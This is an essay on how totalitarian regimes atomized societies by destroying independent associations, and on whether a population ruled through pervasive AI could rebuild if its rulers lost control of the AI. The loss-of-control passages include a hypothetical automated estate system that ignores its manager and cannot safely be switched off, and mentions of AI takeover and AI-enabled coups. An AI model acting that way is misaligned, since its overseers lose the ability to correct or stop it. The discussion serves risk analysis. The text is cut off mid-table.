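# Atomized societies and rebuilding after collapse: the legacy of totalitarian rule and the prospect of rule through AI

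## What is an atomized society, and what would it need in order to rebuild?

An atomized society is one whose members have few ties beyond their families and closest friends, and so have little ability to act together. Several twentieth-century governments tried to create one. The Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and the communist states of Eastern Europe closed or took over independent unions, clubs and charities, put pressure on churches, and pushed people into official organizations. Nearly all of those governments have fallen, but in many of the countries they ruled, people still trust strangers less and join fewer voluntary organizations than people in older democracies do.

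This history is now relevant to artificial intelligence. A government might one day use AI systems for most of its watching, administering and policing, an arrangement called "rule through pervasive AI" here. If the rulers then lost control of those systems, the people might have to restore order and public services themselves. Whether they could would depend partly on how much trust and organization, and how many capable leaders, such rule had left them.

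### Civil society, atomization and trust in strangers

Civil society means the groups that people form freely between the family and the state. *Some Propositions about Civil Society*, by the political scientist Philippe Schmitter (1993), gives a stricter definition. It requires that such groups organize themselves, are independent of both public authorities and private units such as firms and families, and can deliberate and act together without trying to replace the state. An allotment society that elects a treasurer, debates the water bill and petitions the council for a longer lease fits this definition. A state youth league may hold just as many meetings, but its members did not found it and cannot steer it. It is a mass organization, meaning a state-run body that people must join or feel pressure to join.

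Atomization is the breaking of ties between people outside the family, so that they cannot act together. The political theorist Hannah Arendt did much to popularize the word by putting isolated individuals at the centre of her account of totalitarianism. When the lift fails in an ordinary apartment block, somebody knocks on doors, collects signatures and rings the landlord. In an atomized block, each household complains alone or keeps quiet because any neighbour might be an informer, an ordinary citizen who secretly reports to the security police. This suspicion keeps residents from acting together even if no informer lives there.

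People in an atomized society can still have close friends. Howard's *Postcommunist Civil Society in Comparative Perspective* describes lively private circles under communism, where people spoke openly among trusted friends and used connections to find spare parts and scarce goods. An atomized society lacks the looser ties between colleagues, fellow members of organizations, and people who live in the same district.

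Those looser ties depend on trust in strangers, the willingness to rely on people one does not know. Newton and Zmerli, in *Three forms of trust and their association*, distinguish it from trust in particular people or groups. A person can have plenty of one and almost none of the other. A lost wallet is a good test of trust in strangers, since its owner must guess what an unknown finder will do. Finders return wallets about twice as often as people expect, according to the World Happiness Report (2025). Distrust can do damage even when it is mistaken, because people who wrongly expect their neighbours to cheat will hold back from a common effort that would have worked.

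### Regimes that tolerate groups and regimes that replace them

Not every dictatorship atomizes its people. In the 1960s scholars tended to place stable states near either a democratic or a totalitarian pole. Juan Linz, a political scientist who studied Franco's Spain, thought Spain belonged at neither, and in a 1964 article he described a third kind of regime, the authoritarian one. *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, a chapter from Linz and Stepan's 1996 book on transitions to democracy, compares regimes on pluralism, ideology, leadership and mobilization.

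An authoritarian regime allows limited political pluralism and often a good deal of social and economic pluralism. Many of the groups it tolerates are older than the regime. It has no elaborate ideology, seldom mobilizes the population, and has a leader who acts within vague but fairly predictable limits. A totalitarian regime eliminates almost all existing groups, proclaims a utopia, draws people into a vast array of compulsory organizations, and has leaders whose power has no defined limits. The differences in pluralism and mobilization matter most for rebuilding. According to Howard, authoritarian rulers tolerate most groups that do not threaten them, while communist rulers repressed independent groups and also forced citizens into state-controlled substitutes.

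In practice, it can be hard to tell totalitarian regimes from authoritarian ones. Some Spanish critics insisted that Franco's regime had been totalitarian in its early years. Linz, in *Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes*, accepted that the Falange, the Spanish fascist party, had totalitarian ambitions while the Axis powers dominated Europe, but replied that limited pluralism had been part of the regime from the start.

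By the 1980s the authoritarian category had become too broad. Linz and Stepan counted 125 countries that fell short of stable democracy between 1978 and 1987. Only nine received the worst possible score for political rights and civil liberties every year, which left 116 very different states in that one category. Most communist countries fit it badly, because terror had eased after Stalin died in 1953 but independent groups had not returned.

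Linz and Stepan therefore added a "post-totalitarian" type. Such regimes, they write, "did away with the worst aspects of repression" but kept most of the means of control. Membership of official bodies was still widespread and compulsory, but it now produced more boredom than enthusiasm, and people withdrew into private life. Security services such as East Germany's Stasi sometimes reached further into society than their bloodier predecessors. The type ranges from "frozen" Czechoslovakia between 1977 and 1989, where a few critics were at liberty but nearly every control remained, to "mature" Hungary in the 1980s, where the underground journal *Beszélő* printed 20,000 copies an issue.

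In the companion chapter *The Implications of Prior Regime Type for Transition Paths and Consolidation Tasks*, Linz and Stepan rate how independent civil society is under each regime. The ratings are their judgments about ideal types and are not based on a survey.

| Regime type | Independent groups | State-run mass organizations | Autonomy of civil society, as Linz and Stepan rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
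| Authoritarian | Many, if they pose no threat | Few, with little mobilization | Medium to high |
| Totalitarian | Almost none | Many, compulsory and intense | Low |
| Post-totalitarian | Dissident circles and some tolerated niches | Many, compulsory and routine | Low to medium |

The same chapter calls a society that has come through totalitarian rule "flattened," which is close to what atomized means here. It also warns that post-totalitarian countries carry legacies that purely authoritarian ones do not. Most of the survey data on lasting damage, discussed later, come from countries that went through a period of terror and then decades of duller control, so the data cannot easily separate the effects of the two.

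### When the state stops, and when the AI stops obeying

The fall of a regime is different from the collapse of a state. Zartman, a scholar of conflict and negotiation, reserves "state collapse" for a situation in which authority, law and political order have all fallen apart, which goes deeper than a coup or a riot. The police, the army and government offices stop functioning, so a family whose house is burgled may find the police station empty, the court shut and no clerk to replace the stolen title deeds. Most of Eastern Europe did not reach that point in 1989, when governments fell but the trains kept running and the schools stayed open.

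Somalia's state did collapse, and the political scientist Robert Rotberg treats it as the model case. His chapter *Failed States, Collapsed States, Weak States* calls a collapsed state a "vacuum of authority" and ranks security first among the things a state owes its people. The chapter, which predates the 2003 invasion of Iraq, also names Iraq and North Korea as states that could implode once their dictators fell, because repression alone held them together. Iraq did descend into militia violence after the invasion, but the occupying powers had dissolved its army, so it is not a clean test of his prediction.

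In AI safety, "loss of control" means that AI systems no longer follow the people in charge of them and cannot readily be stopped. For example, a housing company might give one automated system charge of an estate's heating, door locks and rent. If the system starts to ignore the manager, he may be afraid to switch it off in January because it also keeps the pipes from freezing. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers only cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", and builds its framework on the difference between the two. A population could recover if regaining control were extremely costly, but would have no means of recovering if it were impossible.

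*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control comes in degrees, and any claim about it has to specify who holds it. The tenants on the estate lost much of their control when the company stopped consulting them, and the manager lost control later. Like the tenants, a population ruled through pervasive AI would already have lost much of its own control, and its ruler's loss of control would add to that.

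A state that lost control of its AI systems would not necessarily collapse, since the systems might go on policing and administering with nobody in command. But trying to stop them could cause a collapse. Gruetzemacher's most drastic measures against a hostile AI include shutting down power and production, which would also shut down the offices of a state that had handed them to AI.

### Who calls the meeting?

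If the police, the water supply and food deliveries in a town of 20,000 people all stopped in the same week, neighbours would probably cope for the first few days. Even people who have never joined an organization will help dig the family next door out of rubble. After the 1999 earthquake in north-western Turkey, which killed about 17,000 people, official agencies could not at first deliver or coordinate aid. *Emergent groups and spontaneous volunteers in urban disaster response* (2017) cites a survey in which 34 percent of victims said most of their immediate help came from family, neighbours and their own efforts, while only 10.3 percent mentioned state authorities.

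Running a waterworks for three months is harder, and an earthquake usually leaves a working state outside the damaged area. In the imagined town, somebody has to call a meeting. If the town has a volunteer fire brigade, a parish and a union branch at the pumping station, half a dozen people could call one by evening. These organizations have a hall, and their members know who lives on which street and are used to turning up.

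People then have to leave their homes unguarded, sit among several hundred people they hardly know, and agree to pool their private stores of food on the promise that others will do the same. Without some trust in strangers, they will stay at home.

Finally, rebuilding requires leaders whom people believe. People may boil their water or accept a flour ration on the word of an engineer or grocer who has dealt honestly with them for years. These leaders need not hold office, but they need a good reputation, and experience chairing meetings or keeping accounts helps. People usually gain both inside organizations, so a society that loses its organizations tends to lose its leaders too. Trust, organizations and leaders together make up what may be called rebuilding capacity. Fuel, spare parts and foreign aid matter as well, but a society needs people who can distribute them.

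Now suppose that the town's only organizations had belonged to the state. The former party secretary has the keys and the membership lists, and many residents assume that any official notice is a lie. Linz and Stepan expect something similar at the national level when a mass uprising brings down a "frozen" regime. People connected with the old order may well form the interim government and then win elections, because society has too few independent organizations to produce rivals. Where the state itself has collapsed, Rotberg finds that people turn to warlords and clan leaders for protection. Someone nearly always takes charge eventually, so the practical question is whether the residents have any say in who it is.

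### The argument in five steps

The worry about AI and rebuilding rests on a chain of claims:

1. Totalitarian rule destroys independent groups and puts its own in their place.
2. The damage outlasts the regime.
3. Rebuilding after a collapse needs the trust, organizations and leaders that such rule destroyed.
4. Rule through pervasive AI would destroy more of them than earlier regimes did.
5. So a population whose ruler lost control of the AI could not reorganize.

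The claims that totalitarian states destroyed independent groups and that the damage lasted are historical, and decrees, police files and surveys can support or undermine them. The claim that rebuilding needs what was destroyed is also historical, but it is harder to establish because it is a claim about necessity. One well-documented case of an atomized society that rebuilt quickly would weaken it, and the Turkish survey already suggests that it does not hold for the first days of a disaster. Schmitter argues that civil society helps consolidate democracy but cannot do so alone, so a town with every club intact might still fail to rebuild.

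No government has yet ruled through AI in this way, so what AI would do to association is a prediction, based on partial precedents and reasoning about what the technology allows. The conclusion is a further prediction that depends on the first. It also assumes, though the list leaves this out, that public services would stop when the ruler lost control and that no outside power would step in. Finally, "could not reorganize" is a much stronger claim than "would reorganize slowly and badly", and history may support only the weaker one.

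No published study appears to examine the conclusion directly. Most writing on AI and dictatorship is about how a ruler might gain or keep power. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could help a regime crush resistance and outlive its founder. It puts the chance of such a permanent regime below 1 percent and says 80,000 Hours knows of nobody whose work focuses entirely on the problem. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* considers how a few people could seize a state with an AI workforce loyal to them. In both scenarios, the AI continues to serve someone's purpose.

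*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) comes nearer, arguing that authoritarian states would lose control both of AI systems and of growing numbers of redundant and disaffected citizens. But this is still a problem for rulers rather than citizens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likens a sudden AI takeover to the 1973 military coup in Chile, as an event that is hard to prevent and hard to reverse. The comparison may be too hopeful here. Howard classes Chile among the post-authoritarian countries, whose rulers left many groups intact, and a population without such groups would have more to rebuild.

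Gruetzemacher's framework comes closest, because it includes recovery after control has been lost. It recommends preparing food supplies, medicines, power grids and the continuity of government in advance. Stockpiles and spare generators would serve an atomized population as well as any other, but continuity of government depends on officials whom people are willing to follow.

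## How did totalitarian states destroy independent associations, and what survived?

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and within a year his party controlled Germany's trade unions, its professional bodies and many of its clubs. The Soviet government took more than a decade to reach the same point, and did much of the work through licensing offices. But both regimes closed or took over independent groups, pressed people into official ones, removed leaders, encouraged denunciation, and made jobs and housing depend on loyalty. Stalin's police also punished people for their friendships, which Arendt, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), thought did more than any other method to atomize Soviet society.

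### Licences and takeovers

Just before the First World War, the Russian Empire had about 10,000 private societies. The Bolsheviks suppressed those they considered counter-revolutionary but at first let many others carry on without any paperwork. *Legislation on Societies and Unions of Soviet Russia* (Tumanova and Safonov, 2022) traces the decrees that ended this freedom.

From August 1922, every society had to register with the NKVD, which was then the interior ministry, and hand over its charter, the minutes of its founding meeting and a list of its founders. Any society that missed the two-week deadline had to close. Historians disagree about how much this changed. Korzhikhina thinks the ministry gained the right to supervise societies but did not really direct them. Kiseleva thinks registering already meant getting permission, and that the party's Central Committee had the final say.

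A stricter decree of February 1928 allowed only citizens with the right to vote to found or run a society, which shut out people whom the state classed as former exploiters. Officials could refuse a charter if a society's aims were vague or if an approved society already had the same ones. They could therefore stop members who fell out with the committee of an approved beekeeping society from starting a second. That summer the NKVD ordered all societies to register again within six months, and it refused many of them. Syria's law on associations gave officials similar powers of refusal.

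By July 1932, societies had to follow the state's economic plan and obey instructions from the bodies that supervised them. With few exceptions, they could no longer defend their members' legal or economic interests, which is much of what a union or mutual-aid society is for. They had three months to submit a new charter or close.

In January 1928 the Russian republic, the largest in the Soviet Union, had 4,480 voluntary societies with 1.4 million members. About a tenth were scientific or technical, which suggests several hundred. After 1932 only 16 scientific societies remained under the republic's education ministry. The two counts may not cover quite the same bodies, but the fall is too large for that to explain. Some societies dissolved themselves because they saw no future in a one-party state.

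The Nazis worked faster because they mostly took organizations over whole, a process they called *Gleichschaltung*, or "coordination." Robert Ley, a senior party official, planned the seizure of the trade unions eleven days in advance. In his *Circular on the Action to "Coordinate" the Free Trade Unions*, Ley (1933) ordered stormtroopers and the SS to occupy union offices and the branches of the workers' bank at ten in the morning on 2 May. They were to arrest the unions' chairmen and district secretaries but urge local chairmen and ordinary staff to stay at work, with Nazi commissioners countersigning the receipts. Ley did not want workers to feel under attack, so he froze union funds only until the evening of 4 May and insisted that benefits go out as usual afterwards. Members might have collected the same benefits from the same clerks that week, but they had lost any say over who ran their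 unions.

The union leaders had not prepared to resist. According to German History in Documents and Images, several of them supported the regime's May Day celebrations, hoping to merge their unions into a single national one, and did not know that Ley had been planning to abolish the unions since early April. The remaining unions submitted two days after the raids.

Many groups submitted to the Nazis without being raided. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Gleichschaltung* describes a "self-coordination" from below, in which Germans brought their own institutions into line. Hitler remarked that events were moving "much faster than we ever dared to hope." Sports teams, choirs and craft associations with ties to the old parties or unions had to disband, and the rest came under Nazi direction.

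The best-known local study is by the historian William Sheridan Allen, who spent two years studying the archives and newspapers of Northeim, a small town in Lower Saxony, and interviewed its residents. *All Politics is Local* (Bergerson, 2008), a review of that work, notes that local elites made Nazism respectable and that it spread through the town's overlapping social organizations. Northeim's clubs did not protect the town and probably helped the party reach people, since whoever captures a club can use its treasury and membership list.

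### Compulsory belonging

After destroying independent associations, both regimes replaced them with their own. The German Labour Front replaced the unions in May 1933, and workers were forced to join it, according to the Holocaust Memorial Day Trust's *2 May 1933*. It put national production ahead of its members' interests, but its leisure branch, Strength through Joy, offered them cheap holidays, music lessons and theatre tickets. Writers, musicians and actors could work only if they belonged to bodies under Joseph Goebbels's Reich Culture Chamber. The Hitler Youth became the only legal youth organization, and in 1939 membership became compulsory.

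Soviet leaders also wanted people to join organizations. Nikolai Bukharin, the party theorist who edited *Pravda*, called in the 1920s for "hundreds and thousands" of voluntary societies and circles to serve as auxiliaries, linking the masses to the main workers' organizations. Between 1918 and 1920, union congresses had already declared the trade unions official organs of the state. The voluntary societies set up cells in factories, schools and villages. The largest of the late 1920s, including a civil defence league and the Down with Illiteracy society, had millions of members, but they did not count as civil society under Schmitter's definition.

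The Soviet Communist Party did not spare loyal groups that acted independently. In April 1932 it dissolved the Russian Association of Proletarian Writers, a communist body that had spent years hounding other writers on the party's behalf. In the decree, reproduced in *Reconstruction of Literary and Artistic Organizations* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History), the Central Committee worried that such associations might encourage "elitist withdrawal" from political tasks. The party planned a single union for all writers who supported the government. Painters, musicians and architects lost their associations in the same way, according to OSA Archivum.

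People's experience of official organizations varied. Many Soviet citizens who were young in the 1930s later remembered real enthusiasm, which the historians Sheila Fitzpatrick and Alf Lüdtke emphasized in a joint essay of 2009. Eurozine's *'It's important to be open'* summarizes their view that people under both regimes longed to be part of a larger whole. Others endured the meetings. Scholars give long experience of compulsory membership as one reason why few people joined organizations after communism, which a later section discusses.

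### Leaders and informers

Ley's circular separated union leaders from union staff because a movement without its chairmen can function for a while but cannot easily organize resistance. The Soviet state targeted a much broader group. During the collectivization of farming, which began at the end of the 1920s, it seized the property of several million *kulaks*, the prosperous peasants whom it regarded as exploiters, and deported them, so villages lost many of their most successful farmers.

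Another wave of arrests came in 1937 and 1938, during the Great Purges. In *Everyday Stalinism*, Fitzpatrick (1999) describes how local organizations kept lists of former priests and nuns, former officers of the anti-Bolshevik armies and former members of other political parties, and how the police picked people from these lists. Many of them had once run a parish, a party branch or a company of soldiers, so their arrest removed people who had learned to lead outside the Communist Party.

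The Soviet Union still had plenty of capable managers. From the late 1920s the state sent workers, peasants and young communists to engineering schools, and the purges opened posts for them. Fitzpatrick calls them the "Brezhnev generation," after the later Soviet leader, and notes that they stayed in power for almost half a century. But they had learned to manage in organizations that took instructions from above, and few had ever had to win an open election or persuade volunteers.

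Informers made it risky to speak in front of people one did not know well. In 1937 Soviet citizens also often denounced one another in public. After a show trial or a major party meeting, staff at an office or factory would gather to "draw conclusions," which meant finding a hidden enemy among themselves, preferably somebody important. The 800-member party organization at one Iaroslavl factory met every evening for more than a month before it managed to elect a committee. Anyone who voted for a man the police later arrested might look like his accomplice. Some workers grew so tired of these meetings that they drew up a list of managers to denounce as wreckers and approved it by vote. In a popular play that year, a captured spy estimates how many thousand agents his country has in the Soviet Union, and is told that the Soviet side has 170 million, its entire population.

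In Northeim, ordinary residents also promoted the terror by denouncing and shunning people. Fletcher (2002) summarizes Allen's conclusion that terror and rumour together destroyed trust in the town and "atomized" it. An early reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Allen was trying to prove too much from one small town. There had been intimidation but little violence, and three Social Democrats went to a concentration camp, but only in the middle of the war.

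If the reviewer was right about the violence, fear was effective in Northeim and took the regime little effort to create. But Allen's interviews need to be read cautiously. Bergerson argues that residents who told Allen they had not understood what Nazism was had in fact known quite well. Those residents also had a motive to exaggerate how frightened they had been, since fear would help excuse them. East Germany is an easier place to study how long this kind of mistrust lasts, because records of Stasi informers survive there.

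### Jobs, homes and school places

People who anger their government can usually still work for someone else, but in Soviet cities of the 1930s the state had closed private businesses and become nearly the only employer. It also issued the papers that people needed for basic daily activities. During the famine of 1932-33 it introduced internal passports and urban residence permits, which the secret police administered. People who had lost the vote because of their class origin could not enter higher education, and during the purges students could be denounced for having a kulak father.

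The German state controlled less of the economy, but unemployment was high in 1933. A law of 7 April dismissed Jews and political opponents from the civil service and other posts, including those of judges, teachers and professors. Many others rushed to join the Nazi Party to protect their jobs, and the Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that not all of them joined out of conviction. This makes it hard to infer belief from membership figures.

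This kind of dependence hurts independent groups even when the police leave them alone. A group needs someone to lend a room, print notices and look after the dues. A schoolteacher who might have done this under an ordinary dictatorship would risk her job, her home and her children's education under a totalitarian one.

### The friends of the accused

During the purges, the Soviet police arrested people, interrogated them until they named their associates, and then arrested those associates in turn. The families, friends and colleagues of an "enemy of the people" were at high risk, and the state ran special labour camps for the wives of "traitors to the motherland."

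Fitzpatrick's examples show how little contact with a suspect person was enough to endanger someone. The novelist Iurii Olesha got into trouble for having been a defendant's drinking companion and for defending the poet Boris Pasternak, who had not signed a collective call to execute two disgraced party leaders. Another writer came under suspicion for befriending and giving money to former supporters of Trotsky. After the execution of the general Iona Iakir in June 1937, *Pravda* reported a letter in which his wife renounced and cursed him. She had probably written it under pressure, and she and her teenage son still went to the camps.

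People did try to protect one another. Regional officials and factory managers belonged to "family circles," groups of colleagues who covered for each other. One industrial manager sacrificed his right-hand man to a prosecution for sabotage but gave him 12,000 rubles for his defence. Officials in the Far East gave a threatened colleague 5,500 rubles and a pass for the Moscow train so he could plead his case. In Ivanovo, a party secretary who refused to approve the arrest of former Trotskyites was accused of protecting them.

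By the middle of 1937 the party leadership was treating such help as a crime in itself. Historians know of most of these cases because prosecutors listed the acts of protection as charges. Successful protection would have left fewer traces, so the files show that solidarity existed but not how common it was.

### Isolation and loneliness

Arendt argued that totalitarian states destroyed associations to isolate people. In her account, war, inflation and unemployment had already broken up the social classes that once gave Germans a place and a party to vote for, and the Nazis recruited from the isolated individuals who were left. In Russia, she wrote, Stalin "had first to create artificially that atomized society."

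Arendt describes Stalin breaking up Soviet society group by group. He drained power from the soviets, the elected councils that still represented localities and nationalities, and then destroyed the peasants as a class through deportation and famine. Next, the Stakhanov movement set factory workers competing for output records and rewarded a small elite, and in 1938 a compulsory labour book tied workers more closely to the state. Finally, from 1936 to 1938, Stalin purged the officials who had carried out the earlier campaigns. In Arendt's account, he attacked these groups because their members shared interests that did not come from the party, though she stresses that none was plotting against him. She cites a Soviet demand to finish with "the neutrality of chess," since people who play chess for its own sake care about something the state did not give them.

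Hannah Arendt thought that guilt by association did the most damage. When police arrest a man and suspect everyone who knew him, his friends can best show their innocence by quickly accusing him. A careful person foresees this and avoids close friendships, even if he has no secrets, so that as few people as possible might one day need to ruin him to save themselves. On this account, people can drop their friends without believing the propaganda.

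Arendt distinguishes two conditions that the destruction of independent associations can produce. Isolation is political, and occurs when "there is nobody who will act with me." Loneliness affects the whole of life, and is the feeling of being deserted by all human companionship. An ordinary tyranny isolates people but largely leaves their private lives alone. A printer living under a military dictator may have no union and no newspaper to write for, yet he can still take pride in his work and complain about the dictator over dinner with friends. Arendt argues that totalitarian rule reaches into private life as well. It relies on people who feel that they belong nowhere, and offers them a place in the movement.

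When such a regime falls, she wrote, its followers lose the movement and go back to being isolated individuals, who either accept a new role in a changed world or sink into their old despair. She still saw some hope, because totalitarian rule carries "the germs of its own destruction" and every birth brings somebody into the world who can begin something new. But she feared that the damage might spread too far before any such beginning could take hold.

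Her history has weak points. She wrote before the Soviet archives opened. She credits Lenin with encouraging independent trade unions, but Tumanova and Safonov show that unions had become state organs by 1920 and that societies had to register with the state starting in 1922, while Lenin still headed the government. Northeim had many social organizations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Nazis found a society already in fragments.

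### Favours, black markets and believers

Historians of daily life object more broadly that people in these societies dealt with one another all the time. Shops in Soviet cities emptied in the early 1930s, and nobody could live on what they officially sold. People got what they needed through *blat*, an exchange of favours among acquaintances. A friend at a warehouse could find a coat, and one at a shoe factory could supply decent shoes. A collective-farm bookkeeper exiled from Leningrad sent wood to the director of a city garage in return for flour and sugar. The two men also went hunting together.

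*Everyday Stalinism* draws on interviews that Harvard researchers held with Soviet refugees after the war. Those who talked about exchanging favours described it as friendship, and one quoted a saying that a person needs "not 100 rubles but 100 friends." The refugees were not a representative sample and might have been unusually resourceful, but Soviet sources also suggest that these favours mattered. In 1940 Petr Gattsuk, a citizen of Novgorod, complained to a deputy head of government that a person without *blat* (favours obtained through connections) might as well have no civil rights, and the satirical magazine *Krokodil* joked about *blat* constantly.

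Black markets also needed considerable trust. Neighbours knew which woman in the building had cloth to sell and came by in the evening to look at it. Middlemen met peasants on the road to market, bought their cucumbers in bulk and resold them at a higher price, sometimes protected by the officials who collected the market's taxes. Fitzpatrick judges that this second economy probably mattered more to ordinary people than legal private trade had in the 1920s.

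Religion survived as well, though with far less organization. After years of church closures and arrests, more than half of the adults who answered the question about religion in the 1937 Soviet census said they were believers. That same year, the party's leadership ordered mass arrests that included religious sectarians. The Catholic Church in Poland was an exception, as it kept its parishes and a public role under communism, which later mattered for the Solidarity movement.

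Fitzpatrick and Lüdtke also question the assumption that weaker family ties must leave people lonely. In a passage quoted in Dickinson College's *Breaking and Mending of Social Bonds*, they write that families "are not necessarily harmonious," and some people were glad to escape theirs.

Someone defending Arendt might reply that she was describing a tendency that no regime had completed. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Hannah Arendt's Theory of Totalitarianism* reads her this way, arguing that only a perfect totalitarian government could rely on terror alone, and that until then people keep some capacity to act on their own. This reading defends the theory, but it also means that evidence of surviving friendships can no longer count against it.

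### Who was left out

The stronger reply is that the ties survived, but *blat* worked for insiders at the expense of whoever was standing in the queue. In a *Krokodil* cartoon, a store manager greets every customer by name, and a woman asks whether he really knows them all. The clerk answers that of course he does, because the manager does not sell to people he does not know. One refugee told the Harvard interviewers that nobody would help a poor man because he had nothing to offer in return. Fitzpatrick found that some people who claimed to be too unimportant for *blat* had used it, so the circle was wider than they admitted, but a newcomer still had to be liked or useful to get in.

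Networks of favours could stretch over long distances. Factories and trusts sent agents around the country to find scarce supplies, and one former agent for a sugar trust described making friends with officials wherever he went, usually over vodka. In a crisis, a man who knows which depot has sugar and who holds its key would be useful, but he is less likely to be someone a whole town trusts to share the sugar out.

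Favour networks also had no meetings, no officers and no way to make decisions together, so they were poorly equipped to act in public as groups. They depended on the state they were cheating. Even the black market dealt mainly in goods the state had produced and relied on contacts in state offices. If the factories and warehouses had stopped operating, many people in these networks would have had nothing left to trade.

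The historians' evidence is therefore strong against Arendt's claim about loneliness but much weaker against her claim about isolation. Most people in Stalin's cities probably had friends who would get them a pair of shoes during a shortage, but far fewer had anyone who would join them in a public protest about it.

### North Korea

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, longer than the Communist Party ruled Russia. A United Nations report of September 2025, based on hundreds of interviews, describes a system of compulsory mass organizations. According to Human Rights Watch's summary (2025), these organizations spread ideology, watch their members and mobilize them for forced labour, and everyone must attend weekly self-criticism sessions. The report concludes that no other population today lives under such restrictions.

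Everyone also belongs to an *inminban*, or neighbourhood unit. 38 North's *Visualizing the Inminban* (2026) reports that each unit has 10 to 40 houses and a leader chosen by the local people's committee. Ishimaru and Kang (2025), who report through contacts inside the country, give a range of 20 to 50 households. The units organize street cleaning, road repairs and compost making, pass down government orders, and keep track of what each resident does, so neighbours who work together must also watch one another.

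The government has recently tightened this system. In March 2025 it brought hundreds of unit heads to Pyongyang for a national meeting, the first under Kim Jong Un, according to NK News, *Rare North Korean event gathers heads of 'people's units' that spy on citizens* (2025). Daily NK, a news site that relies on anonymous sources, reports that unit heads must now hold at least one meeting a week and send the police written reports on residents' unusual remarks. One purpose is to catch people who still talk about unification with South Korea. In February 2026 Asiapress described sessions at a shoe factory and a steel factory in the border city of Hyesan, where public denunciation left people with a lasting stigma. The method is close to that of the Soviet meetings of 1937.

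During the North Korean famine of the 1990s, which killed at least several hundred thousand people, the state's ration system broke down and many families survived by trading. Private markets, called *jangmadang*, grew out of this trade and became part of ordinary life, along with a new wealthy class. The markets also gave rise to credit. Asiapress (2026) reported in May that, until recently, families who received money from relatives who had defected to South Korea had good credit with market traders. So decades of neighbourhood surveillance did not prevent people from lending to one another, even to families the state had reason to suspect.

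This trust was limited. A trader who knows that a family receives money from a daughter in Seoul has good reason to expect repayment, but would have no such reason with a stranger. The trust was also easy to attack. Since late March 2026, officials have used ideological struggle sessions to condemn private trade and remittances, and the same families now avoid drawing attention. Human Rights Watch reports in *North Korea* (2026) that the government increased surveillance and market restrictions during 2025.

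Evidence from inside the country is thin. Much of it comes from escapees or secret contacts, many of them near the Chinese border, where trade and outside news are easiest to get. Markets may matter less in the interior. There is also no sign in these accounts of an independent traders' association, the step that would turn a market into civil society.

The table shows the pattern across the three countries. It is simplified, since the Nazis left much more private business in place than the other two regimes did.

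| Area of life | What the state destroyed or took over | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Independent unions and professional bodies | Official unions, with their staff and membership lists |
| Clubs and learned societies | Nearly all independent ones | A few licensed societies and state-run leisure groups |
| Leadership | Priests, rival politicians, union chairmen and successful farmers | Managers trained inside official organizations |
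| Friendship | Many ties to people under suspicion | Small private circles and networks of favours |
| Trade | Most legal private trade in the Soviet Union and North Korea | Black markets, and North Korea's *jangmadang* |
| Religion | Much of its public organization | Private belief and some underground worship |

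## Does mistrust outlast the regime that caused it?

As the East German regime fell in late 1989, Stasi officers began to destroy their files. Protesters occupied the offices and saved many of the records. These show how many informers worked in almost every county, and researchers have used them to measure how far mistrust outlived the regime.

### The informers

In the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 informers. The informers made up just under one percent of the population. Officers chose the informers, generally turned volunteers away, and very rarely forced anyone. Some informers agreed out of conviction and others to help their careers. They all kept their normal jobs, because the Stasi wanted reports from people whom the targets already trusted.

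The Stasi often acted on these reports without arresting anyone. A student might lose a university place, or a worker a promotion, and relatives often got into trouble too. Most people knew there were informers, and one writer compared the Stasi's presence to a "scratching T-shirt." The Stasi also spread mistrust deliberately. A 1976 directive listed the "engendering of mistrust and mutual suspicion within groups" among its methods, as quoted in Malfetano's (2024) slides on *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*.

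### Comparing neighbours across a border

In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) asked whether people from heavily watched counties were less trusting after reunification. They used a household survey that East Germans joined in 1990, matched respondents to the counties where they had lived in 1989, and followed them until 2010, even if they moved.

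Across East Germany, people from counties with more Stasi informers trusted strangers slightly more than people from counties with fewer. This simple comparison is misleading, because the Stasi may have put more informers in places where people were already active and well connected, which would hide any damage the informers did.

In a 2019 working paper, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The government had drawn the districts hastily and unsystematically in 1952. The districts could not make laws, so people on both sides lived under the same rules, but each Stasi district office decided for itself how to watch its territory. Two adjoining counties could have similar farms and factories but very different numbers of informers, because one came under a more zealous office.

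A county might still have more informers than its neighbour for local reasons, such as a chemical works with a restless workforce, and that restlessness might itself affect trust. The economists therefore predicted each county's informer density from the average density in the *other* counties of the same district. This prediction captures the zeal of a district chief, which raises density in every county, but leaves out the effect of a restless factory, which raises it only in its own. Economists call such a predictor an instrument.

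The method works only if nothing else that affects trust changed at the district borders. The economists found no significant differences between the paired counties in voter turnout, support for extreme parties, unemployment or self-employment in the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed. Controlling for political arrests barely changed the results, which suggests that the damage came from the informers rather than the arrests. But the district average is only a moderately strong predictor, and the comparison covers just 14 districts. The trust result also changes from slightly positive in the raw data to negative at the borders, so it depends heavily on the design being right.

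### How large was the damage?

The economists counted only operative informers, the ones who did the spying. The average county had 38 of them for every 10,000 residents. They measured the effect of having 14 more per 10,000, which is one standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varied between counties).

| Outcome after reunification | Effect of one standard deviation more informers | What it amounts to |
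|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | Down 0.1 of a standard deviation | A person in the middle of the ranking falls to about the 46th percentile |
| Reciprocity, which falls as people become readier to retaliate | Down 0.18 of a standard deviation | The same person falls to about the 43rd percentile |
| Intention to vote | Down 4.5 percentage points | About one person in 22 |
| Monthly income of people in work | Down 84 euros | As much as 0.6 fewer years of schooling |
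| Time spent unemployed | Up 1.4 percentage points | About five days a year |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | Down 1.6 percentage points | About one person in 60 |

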